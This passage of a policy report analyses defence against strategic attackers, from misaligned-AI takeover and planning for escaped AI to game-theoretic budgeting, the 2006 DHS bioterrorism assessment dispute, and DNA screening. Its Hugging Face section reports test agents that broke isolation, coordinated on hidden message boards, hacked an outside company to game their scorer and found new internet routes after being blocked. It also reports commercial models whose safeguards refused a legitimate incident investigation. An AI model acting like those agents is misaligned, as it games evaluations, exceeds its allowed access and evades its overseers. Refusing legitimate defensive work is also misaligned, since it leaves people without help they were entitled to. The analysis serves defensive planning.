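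Wiblin thought the objection might be right if AI went from human level to vastly superhuman within weeks. If progress is gradual, a rogue AI will at first be only somewhat more capable than people and will face opponents with plenty of computing power. Each added obstacle makes an attack less attractive. Moulange said that people who think nothing can control advanced AI, and who put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent, could reasonably ignore biology, but he thought everyone else should take it seriously.

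The speed of AI progress also determines how long a higher threshold delays a takeover. A defense that doubles the threshold delays it by a year if an AI's capability doubles every year, but by only a month if capability doubles every month.

### Planning for an AI that has escaped control

Most AI safety research tries to prevent people from losing control of AI, but Gruetzemacher asks what they could do after losing it. The paper covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A response plan can't help if regaining control is impossible, so defenders have to act beforehand to make recovery possible, even if it would still be "extremely costly".

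Gruetzemacher recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits that no AI can get around, rather than expecting people to outsmart a superintelligence. For example, power stations could have shutdown switches that people operate by hand, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorization. Governments could also monitor biological engineering equipment, which would hinder terrorists as well as AI systems. The paper describes such regulation as politically harder than improving security, but this part of the plan most directly supports the case for biosecurity against both threats.

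These preparations don't depend on an AI's intent, but the response to an incident does. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which many AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise. For accidents, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash, because breaking the connection ends the problem and people can soon reset the system. An adversary might wait for the reset, so officials facing one should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper does not explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart, which officials would need to do to choose a response.

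The most drastic way to contain a misaligned AI is to shut down power and production, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. During a biological attack, a shutdown would also stop the ventilation systems and laboratories needed to fight the disease, so defenders might have to choose between containing the AI and containing the outbreak. Food stocks, medical supplies and backup power would reduce the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects such preparations to make leaders more willing to order one, and so to make the threat more credible to an AI considering an attack.

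### Whether less biological risk means more takeover risk

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against building superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from engineered diseases, as some people want to do. AI speeds up biology in general, so someone could create a disease capable of causing extinction sooner, even without direct help from an AI. According to the essay, only an AI in control of almost everything could rule out such an attack. The biological danger is therefore highest between the arrival of AI that accelerates research and the arrival of superintelligence that controls the world.

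A short period means less biological risk but leaves less time to make AI safe. The essay concludes that biological risk is lowest in the scenarios where takeover risk is highest.

Better biodefense can ease the trade-off over how fast to develop AI. Suppose the biological risk is 1 percent a year. It adds up to about 10 percent over ten years but only 2 percent over two, which seems to favor developing AI quickly. If better defenses cut the annual risk to 0.5 percent, the totals fall to about 5 percent and 1 percent. Taking ten years rather than two then adds 4 percentage points of biological risk instead of 8, so a government that wants more time to make AI safe has an additional reason to invest in biodefense.

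Commenters objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up dangerous research without speeding up the institutions that manage it. One pointed to computer security, where defenders who get a new AI model early can fix flaws before attackers find them. Another agreed about software but doubted that biology would work the same way, since defenders might have to protect whole ecosystems. A third proposed steering AI toward monitoring and other defensive uses, which might gain a lot of time.

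However, some ways of reducing biological risk could make an AI takeover easier. A government might give AI systems broad powers to watch the population and supervise laboratories. If those systems were misaligned, or if a hostile AI seized control of them, the AI would have the powers it needed to take over. A in the earlier formula would then be negative, and the defense could do more harm than good.

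Buterin warned that a powerful AI could turn centralized defenses into weapons. He preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", which means making people harder to harm instead of finding everyone who might harm them. Kokotajlo agreed with the preference but thought it was sometimes impractical. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armor. He thought the most powerful AIs had to be trustworthy whatever else people did.

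### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 defenders faced an attack by AI agents, on computers rather than people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of agents had broken into part of the company, a platform for sharing AI models. By then the company had closed the way in, removed the intruders and replaced the stolen credentials, but it still did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

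On 20 July, OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. It had been testing their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test.

Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported a different motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They examined the agents' recorded reasoning and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

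The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, partly because of this mistake about their own exam, and no analyst there could have been expected to guess that.

The motive is still not entirely clear. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, listed other reasons the agents gave, including finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining shared computing infrastructure. On the day METR's report came out, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions a primary driver, though it also described the agents' worries about the scorer. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were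 often unreliable.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing any of this, which supports building defenses that don't depend on the attacker's motive. But it could only protect its own systems, and to end an attack at its source, someone has to know where it comes from. The agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm and the company began to stop the tests.

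The case also shows how much defenders already depend on AI. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models failed because their safeguards did not account for motive, not because of sabotage, which Demski fears an AI might commit. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program for trusted users, which depends on knowing who the user is.

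According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in a series of lectures that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but without the main escalations, such as seeing humans as obstacles. The attack is a poor guide to how a biological attack would go, because a hospital cannot rebuild a patient the way a company can rebuild an infected computer.

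It does give some support to critics who expect an AI to switch routes. In early July, before the break-in, OpenAI found that agents had misused one of its internal systems. Its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which also erased the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and another way onto the internet. The leaders handling the problem had treated it as a security fault. They had not known about the first board or realized that the agents were working together.

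## Whether a strategic attacker calls for a different defense

Unlike a flood, an attacker may move to the next town because the first one has built a wall. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within days of losing the old one. A defender who expects this has to judge each measure partly by where the attacker would go next, and may divide the whole budget differently as a result.

### Dividing a budget between two sites

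Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared defending against chance with defending against a strategic opponent mathematically. In their model, a defender has a limited budget and several sites, and each unit of money cuts the damage at a site by a fixed amount. If chance decides which site suffers, the defender should concentrate the money where each unit most reduces the expected damage. If an opponent decides, the defender should spread the money to reduce the damage at whichever sites would still suffer most.

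An invented example with two sites shows why. The defender has 8 units of money to spend. An event at site A would do 100 units of damage, and each unit of money spent there cuts the damage by 10. An event at site B would do 80 units of damage, and each unit of money spent there cuts the damage by 5.

Suppose that one event will happen, and that chance sends it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. A unit of money then lowers expected damage by 6 at A (0.6 × 10) but only by 2 at B (0.4 × 5). The defender should spend everything at A, which leaves damage of 20 there and the full 80 at B. The expected damage is

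0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44

An opponent who sees this plan and wants to do as much damage as possible will attack B and cause 80. To limit the worst outcome, the defender has to make the two sites equally attractive. If a is the amount spent at A, this happens when

100 − 10a = 80 − 5(8 − a)

The solution is a = 4. Spending 4 units at each site leaves damage of 60 at both, and moving money from either site to the other would raise damage above 60 at the site that lost it.

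| Plan | Chance | Attacker who wants the most damage | Attacker interested only in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units at A | 44 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 units at each site | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The defender often doesn't know whether the next event will come from chance or from an opponent. If q is the probability that it comes from a strategic attacker who wants to do the most damage, spending everything at A gives expected damage of 44(1 − q) + 80q, or 44 + 36q. The even split always gives 60, so it is better only if q is greater than 4/9.

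No compromise between the two plans does better than both. If q is below 4/9, each unit moved from B to A lowers the expected damage, and if q is above 4/9, each unit moved from B to A beyond the even split raises it. The best plan changes abruptly at 4/9 because the example assumes that the eighth unit of money does as much good as the first. With diminishing returns, which are more realistic, the best plan would usually shift gradually as q rose.

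Golany and colleagues also found that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to potential damage. Splitting the 8 units that way would give A about 4.4 and B about 3.6. The expected damage from chance would be about 58 and the worst case about 62, each higher than under the best plan for that threat.

A defender might still choose the even split against pure chance. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that average losses alone are not enough to guide a risk-averse person. Spending everything at A has a lower average loss but leaves a 40 percent chance of losing 80, which a government might be unable to bear.

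A strategic attacker does more damage than a random one, but money spent on defense is more likely to reduce the losses. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) used data on expected property losses in American cities to compare an attacker who picks the most valuable undefended city with one who strikes at random. Its measure of how much defense can achieve averaged 53 percent against the strategic attacker and less than 9 percent against the random one. When there are many possible targets, a random attack will probably hit an undefended one, whereas a strategic attacker goes for the few most valuable, which the defender knows.

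### The motive inside a worst case

In the last column of the table, the attacker wants to destroy only A, perhaps as a symbol. A defender who knows this can spend everything at A and hold the damage to 20. One who doesn't know it and chooses the even split will suffer 60, so ignoring motive adds 40 to the damage.

Worst-case planners assume the most harmful motive, a wish to do as much damage as possible, even though they may believe they have left motive out. Their plan guarantees that damage will not exceed 60, but it adds 16 units of expected damage if the event turns out to be chance, and 40 if the attacker only ever wanted A.

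A defender who acts on a guess about motive takes a different risk. If the defender spends everything at A and the attacker wants the most damage after all, the loss is 80 instead of 60. If p is the probability that the guess is right, acting on it is better when

20p + 80(1 − p) < 60

This is true whenever p is more than 1/3. A guess that is more likely wrong than right can still be worth acting on here, because a correct guess saves 40 and a wrong one loses only 20. With other numbers, the defender might need to be almost certain.

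Worst-case planning is most attractive when the defender cannot make such a guess. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) recommends it where data are missing or unreliable, because it does not require knowing the opponent's incentives. The defender still needs a list of possible attacks, and the guarantee covers only the attacks on it. If the defender overlooked a site C, an attack there could cause damage far above 60.

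This method differs from defending only the target with the most to lose. A defender who put all 8 units at A because 100 is more than 80 would leave B undefended. The review *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) describes putting all resources into preventing the single worst outcome as generally weak in practice, and reports a recommendation to hedge across several targets instead.

The defender has to choose between concentrating money and spreading it because money spent at A does nothing for B. Suppose the defender could buy a shared measure, like the common functions of all-hazards planning, that cut the damage at each site by 6 for each unit of money. Eight units would leave damage of 52 at A and 32 at B. The expected damage from chance would be 44, equal to the best specialized plan, and the worst case would be 52, better than the even split. The defender would no longer need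 to know whether it faced chance or an attacker intent on the most damage, though a defender who knew that an attacker cared only about A could still reduce the damage by another 32.

But a measure that works against both chance and a strategic attacker is not necessarily worth buying. If the shared measure cut damage by only 4 per unit, it would leave 68 at A and 48 at B. The expected damage from chance would be 60 and the worst case 68, so the specialized plans would be better against both.

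### The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

American officials faced the same problem when they tried to rank biological threats. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess these threats every two years. DHS finished its first assessment in 2006, ranking 28 disease agents by risk to help the government decide what to fund.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the DHS assessment worked. A contractor built an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step into the things that could happen next. The steps ran from a group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and agent, to the number of casualties. Dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability of each branch. The analysts calculated the risk of a sequence of events by multiplying together the probabilities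 along it and the harm it would cause. Engineers use the same method to study accidents at nuclear reactors.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the assessment. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was highly critical. The council called it "a fundamental problem" to represent terrorists' decisions only as random variables. It wanted the analysis to produce the probability of each attack instead of taking it from experts at the start. It explained that experts base their estimates on past events, while terrorists look ahead and adjust to any weakness they see.

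The committee also found mathematical errors, and it thought the models of contagious disease were more detailed than the data could support. DHS had reported each risk only relative to the others, so officials could not tell whether the top-ranked danger was large or small. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

Parnell, Borio and their co-authors, all members of the committee, argued by analogy that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing airliners as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a small number, making the attack seem insignificant.

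The error comes from leaving the probabilities unchanged after the defender acts, not from the multiplication. If a group is certain to attack one of 100 equally attractive targets, each has a 1 percent chance of being attacked, and an analyst who adds up all 100 will get the right total. If the defender then protects one target completely, the group will choose among the other 99, so an attack is still certain. An analyst who keeps the old probabilities will think the risk has fallen by 1 percent.

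The committee proposed three ways to model an attacker who responds to the defense. In one, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood divide the problem into three moves: the government chooses its defenses, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with what it has bought. They assume the attacker can see the defenses because no government could hide spending on that scale from its own taxpayers.

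In their small numerical example, the attacker has three possible attacks, each of which does 10 units of damage if the government does nothing. With a budget of 3, the model's solution leaves damage of 6, 8 and 7. The government then divides its emergency response between the two worst attacks and brings both down to 6.5. Another defense would cut damage from the second attack to 5 but leave the first at 10, so an observant attacker would choose the first.

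Brown and his co-authors acknowledge that their model overestimates what attackers can do. A chapter of the National Academies' review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, calls the approach "very conservative" but defends it as good management. It also claims that the government does better if terrorists pursue some other goal while the government minimizes deaths.

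An attacker with a different goal cannot cause more deaths than the guaranteed maximum, but may not cause fewer either. In the two-site example, every attacker causes 60 deaths against the even split. Even when a different goal does lead to fewer deaths, a defense designed for that goal might have reduced them further.

The guarantee also covers only the harm that the government counts. A plan that minimizes deaths may not stop an attacker who mainly wants disruption, like that caused by the anthrax letters. The committee recommended that DHS also count economic, agricultural and environmental losses, which would help. But officials would then have to decide how much a closed port matters compared with a death, and the attacker may weigh them differently.

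### The department's rebuttal

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review. The department agreed that it should model terrorists' decisions better, but it saw no reason to discard the assessment and said that many risk experts disagreed with the committee about the method.

Its first argument was that the experts had already taken the attackers' intelligence into account in their probabilities. Before giving their estimates, intelligence analysts had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. According to DHS, one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could combine all of this in a single probability.

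DHS also objected that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most harm. A biological attack has many complicated steps, and even the US government, with its advanced models, could not always predict the consequences. Terrorists would act on the consequences they expected, which might be quite different from the real ones. To use the committee's models properly, analysts would have to know what terrorists believed, and DHS said this information did not exist. It added that terrorists' aims were too complex to express easily as a quantity to maximize.

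The point about beliefs is good. In the two-site example, an attacker who wants to do the most damage but wrongly thinks B is worthless will behave exactly like one who cares only about A, so knowing the attacker's motive would not be enough to predict the attacker's behavior. But the argument is also a problem for DHS. If nobody knows what terrorists believe, DHS's own experts didn't know either, and their probabilities must have included guesses about it.

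DHS admitted one mathematical error, in a formula for repeated attacks. It said the error would have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two but did not affect the published results, which were all relative. It also accused the committee of reviewing a disease model planned for 2008 instead of the one used in 2006. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the main one matched 75 to 80 percent of its priorities, but since both methods were the department's own, this is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Outsiders could not check most of these claims against the classified assessment.

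People on both sides had a stake in the outcome. DHS noted that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting one of the proposed replacements at conferences as the best solution. The outside experts who supported DHS, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, later defended the department's method in print with Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment.

The dispute still matters because governments rank risks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reports that President Biden's main counterterrorism strategy used a "risk-based prioritization framework". In June 2026, the White House called for a national register of risks. If the register listed attacks beside floods, it would raise the same difficulty, because officials acting on their own list can make one attack less likely and another more likely.

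### What the attacker can find out

Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, and the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox continued the argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They used invented cases to show how estimates can fail when an attacker learns about them. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they are too likely to fail, and choose the middle one, which would make the ranking wrong. Another attacker might try whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because the attacker used it, and a random ranking would have done just as well.

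A government can avoid these problems by keeping its rankings secret, so Brown and Cox gave another example that involves no leak. An attacker must choose between attack A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and attack B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

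If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B. Defending heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while defending lightly against both saves 480,000.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it would, and uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The heavy defense against B still saves 540,000 lives, but the light defense against both now saves 576,000:

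0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The attacker's motive is the same in both versions, since he only wants to succeed. The best defense changes with his ability to do research, which is part of his capability, so a defender who understood his aims perfectly could still choose the wrong plan.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization for such cases. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what it knows, and chooses the plan with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. Brown and Cox considered an attacker who can research neither attack, only B, or both. By their numbers, defending heavily against B could lead to as many as 342,000 expected deaths, while defending lightly against both leads to at most 144,000. But if the attacker can do no research, the light defense leads to 120,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the heavy defense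 against B.

One of their conclusions does not follow. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because only then might he decide not to attack. He would attack less often, but nearly every attack he made would be one he knew would work. The chance of a successful attack is 72 percent if he can research both and 60 percent if he can research neither, so the defender is safer when the attacker knows less.

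They also showed how past attacks can mislead a defender who doesn't know who carried them out. In their example, attacks of type A had succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 percent, so an analyst would strengthen the defenses against A. But well-trained attackers had mostly used A, and poorly trained ones had mostly used B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A, succeeding 91 percent of the time compared with 50 percent for the well-trained, and 10 percent compared with 5 percent for the poorly trained. Better defenses against A would push both groups toward B, which worked better for both. To avoid this mistake, the defender needs to know what kind of attacker carried out each attack, but not the attacker's motive.

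Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists have. Ezell also cited a military system that aimed to predict international crises with 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the system, which found that a naive model could come close to that accuracy by relying on the recent past, even though such a model misses every new conflict.

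All of these examples are invented. They disprove the general claim that analysts can treat terrorists like earthquakes, since one counterexample is enough for that, but they don't show how often the older method leads to bad advice in practice, or how much worse that advice is.

### Modeling the attacker's aims

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) models bioterrorism with the same sequence of defense, attack and response. It treats the attacker's choices as decisions and leaves to chance only what the attacker doesn't control, such as whether the attack works as planned and whether anyone detects it. In *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (Newswise, 2009), Parnell said that treating these decisions as chance could change the ranking of risks and might underestimate the danger. The 2010 paper illustrates the model with made-up data,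 so its result shows that the two methods can disagree but gives little indication of how much they would disagree about real threats.

They thought the older method was still useful for assessing what adversaries can do, how vulnerable targets are and what an attack would cause, but they objected to using it for the attacker's decisions. Their alternative still requires assumptions about motive, because an analyst cannot work out what someone will decide without assuming what they want. Parnell considered this an advantage, and said that modeling an adversary's objectives would give more insight than listing probabilities for everything it might do. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) later compared several methods on a single problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

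In a newer approach, adversarial risk analysis, the defender considers several motives and sets of beliefs the attacker might have, gives each a probability, and works out what each kind of attacker would do, rather than assuming the worst possible motive. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't require the two sides to know each other's aims. In the two-site example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker cares only about A, a 40 percent chance that it wants to do the most damage, and a 10 percent chance that it cares only about B. Spending everything at A then gives expected damage of 50, which is 10 less than with the even split.

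This partly answers the department's objection about all-knowing attackers, since the defender can allow for a badly informed attacker. The calculations are demanding when both sides make several decisions. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) presents a more efficient way to do them and applies it to a disinformation case.

Analysts still have to estimate the probabilities. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, a RAND study, argues that they can learn attackers' preferences from data on how attackers have responded to defenses. Some attackers switch targets or tactics, some hide, some attack the defenses, and others accept the losses. Analysts might build such a record for bombers and hijackers, who have struck many times, but as Parnell, Borio and their co-authors noted, there have been few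 bioterrorist attacks to learn from.

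## Which biosecurity measures depend on who the attacker is

There have been so few biological attacks to learn from that planners have good reason to want defenses that work without knowing what attackers want. Air filters work this way, but a company that sells DNA has to decide whether a customer is legitimate, and a government that threatens to punish attackers has to find out who they are and what they would hate to lose.

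### Clean air and protective equipment

People catch airborne diseases by breathing in particles that carry the infectious agent. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters trap the particles, and ultraviolet lamps disable the agent. A respirator, a mask that seals against the face, filters the air its wearer breathes.

Engineers often estimate the chance of infection in a shared room with the Wells–Riley equation:

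P = 1 − e^(−D)

Here D is the expected dose, which rises with the time spent in the room and falls as the supply of clean air increases. If D is 1 for a day in an office, each worker has a 63 percent chance of infection. Six times as much clean air would cut D to 1/6 and the chance of infection to 15 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on where the disease came from or what anyone intended.

In a study published in 2009, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. About 35 percent of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with about 10 percent of those breathing air from the ward while ultraviolet lamps were on.

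The effect of masks is harder to measure in daily life. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in a trial covering some 600 villages in Bangladesh. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and COVID-19 cases with symptoms and a positive blood test fell by about a tenth. That is the effect of the campaign, and because most people in the villages still didn't wear a mask properly, it doesn't show how much a mask protects someone who always wears one.

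Clean air and masks work only against diseases that spread through the air, and they would not protect crops such as wheat. If a city can afford filters in only some of its stations, it also has to decide which ones, and a strategic attacker could target the rest.

Few buildings have this protection. In 2023 ASHRAE, an engineering society whose standards many building codes adopt, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but owners don't have to follow it unless a local authority requires it. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, warn that physical defenses cannot grow as fast as AI improves.

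### Disease surveillance

Surveillance shortens the time between the first infections and the first response. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and technicians test sewage, which carries traces from infected people who never see a doctor. Most tests look for one known disease, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a disease nobody was looking for.

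In 2022, after polio paralyzed a man in New York State, officials found the virus in sewage from several counties. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so hospitals would have missed nearly all of this spread. The same sewage tests would have found the virus if someone had released it on purpose.

A system designed around particular attacks can become outdated. The federal BioWatch program was set up to give early warning of a deliberate biological attack. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (Harvard's Belfer Center, August 2026), Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that BioWatch has not kept up with the range of attacks now possible. They want a national monitoring system that combines sewage testing with metagenomic sequencing, and a trust fund to pay for it over several years.

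In 2025 the US federal health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for monitoring diseases, detecting outbreaks and testing samples. A court ordered the department to restore the money while a lawsuit continues, but only to the 23 states that sued and the District of Columbia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

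Disease surveillance can be designed without knowing an attacker's motives, but it has to account for governments that would rather hide an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call China's late reporting of COVID-19 predictable, because Chinese officials had economic and political reasons to delay. They recommend that the United States build ways to detect foreign outbreaks without relying on the host government to report them.

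### Vaccines and treatments

A vaccine targets a particular disease, and most drugs work against one disease or a group of related ones, so whether they work depends on the agent but not on who released it. The United States had stockpiled a newer smallpox vaccine mainly in case of an attack, and in 2022 it used the vaccine against mpox, a related disease that was spreading naturally.

Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines saved between 14 million and 20 million lives in their first year of use. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a mathematical model of what would have happened without vaccines, but even if it is much too high, the vaccines saved millions of lives.

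Officials have to think about attackers when they choose what to stockpile. If they buy only vaccines against the agents that past weapons programs favored, they are betting that the next attacker will choose the same agents. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, and production methods that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease. This would cover more of the agents an attacker might choose, but it would still leave out any family that officials consider unimportant.

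They also propose a reserve of private laboratories and factories for emergencies, similar to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines promise aircraft to the military. To speed up testing, major hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready for clinical trials. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic. But in August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the most adaptable kind in wide use.

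### Screening DNA orders and customers

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from suppliers, which make the sequence the customer specifies. Others make their own on benchtop machines. Suppliers can check the order, the customer or both.

Software checks a DNA order by comparing its sequence with sequences known to be dangerous, and the result is the same whoever placed the order. But a laboratory working on a vaccine may have a good reason to want a dangerous sequence, so the supplier also has to ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The US health department's guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives such sequences.

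Legitimacy is easier to check than motive, but the two are only loosely related. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a government employee, so a check on his employer would not have flagged him. An AI could also get past such a check by persuading an honest scientist to place an order.

The checks also affect many people who pose no danger. If one in a million orders came from an attacker and suppliers wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest orders, they would have to investigate about 10,000 honest orders for every one from an attacker. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) acknowledges that screening can also miss dangerous orders. Nobody knows how many attacks screening has prevented, since a would-be attacker who cannot get an order filled is unlikely to report it.

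Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes its history as a series of reactions. An experiment in 2002 showed that gene synthesis could be misused, and by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software for suppliers.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences research funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report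 suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

These penalties mainly influence the motives of honest people. A university that depends on grants will make sure its staff follow the rules, but an attacker without a grant has no funding to lose. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it.

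NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) for mandatory screening. Major American suppliers also support a market-wide law, which would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

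American rules may have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and want to keep DNA cheap and easy to get for legitimate buyers.

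*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, quoted several American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made.

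### Limits on AI models and biological data

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some reserve certain biological abilities for approved users. Researchers can also restrict the data that models learn these abilities from. The Atlantic Council cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading AI model. These results are a reason to restrict models, but they don't show that the restrictions work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that the effectiveness of many safeguards needs more research.

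AI safeguards are mostly designed to stop dangerous users. A model's refusal to help a terrorist protects the public only if the model behaves as its developers intended, so refusals are a poor defense against the model itself. Restrictions on data and laboratory equipment could still hinder a misaligned AI if it did not already have the data and could not get people with approved access to help it.

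It is hard to judge users from what they type. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which people hid which country they were in while asking the company's model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is suspicious in that context, but it doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack, because they might only want to use a service that isn't available where they live.

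Restricting data can make it harder for scientists to find cures. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher, proposes tiers of access, in which most biological data stays open and only legitimate scientists can use the data that is easiest to misuse. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a federal office to oversee this. Either plan would bring back the customer check, and it would be just as hard to tell who is a legitimate scientist.

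Google DeepMind has developed a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the watermark as a possible aid to DNA suppliers. A supplier could learn something from it about where a design came from, but not what the customer intends to do with the design.

Most limits on leading AI models in the United States are still voluntary, according to another article from the Belfer Center. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose mandatory biosecurity tests before release and mandatory incident reports afterwards. Officials may find it hard to choose among such measures. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers have done a lot to evaluate AI risk but much less to develop practical ways of reducing it.

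### RAND's strategy for several kinds of attacker

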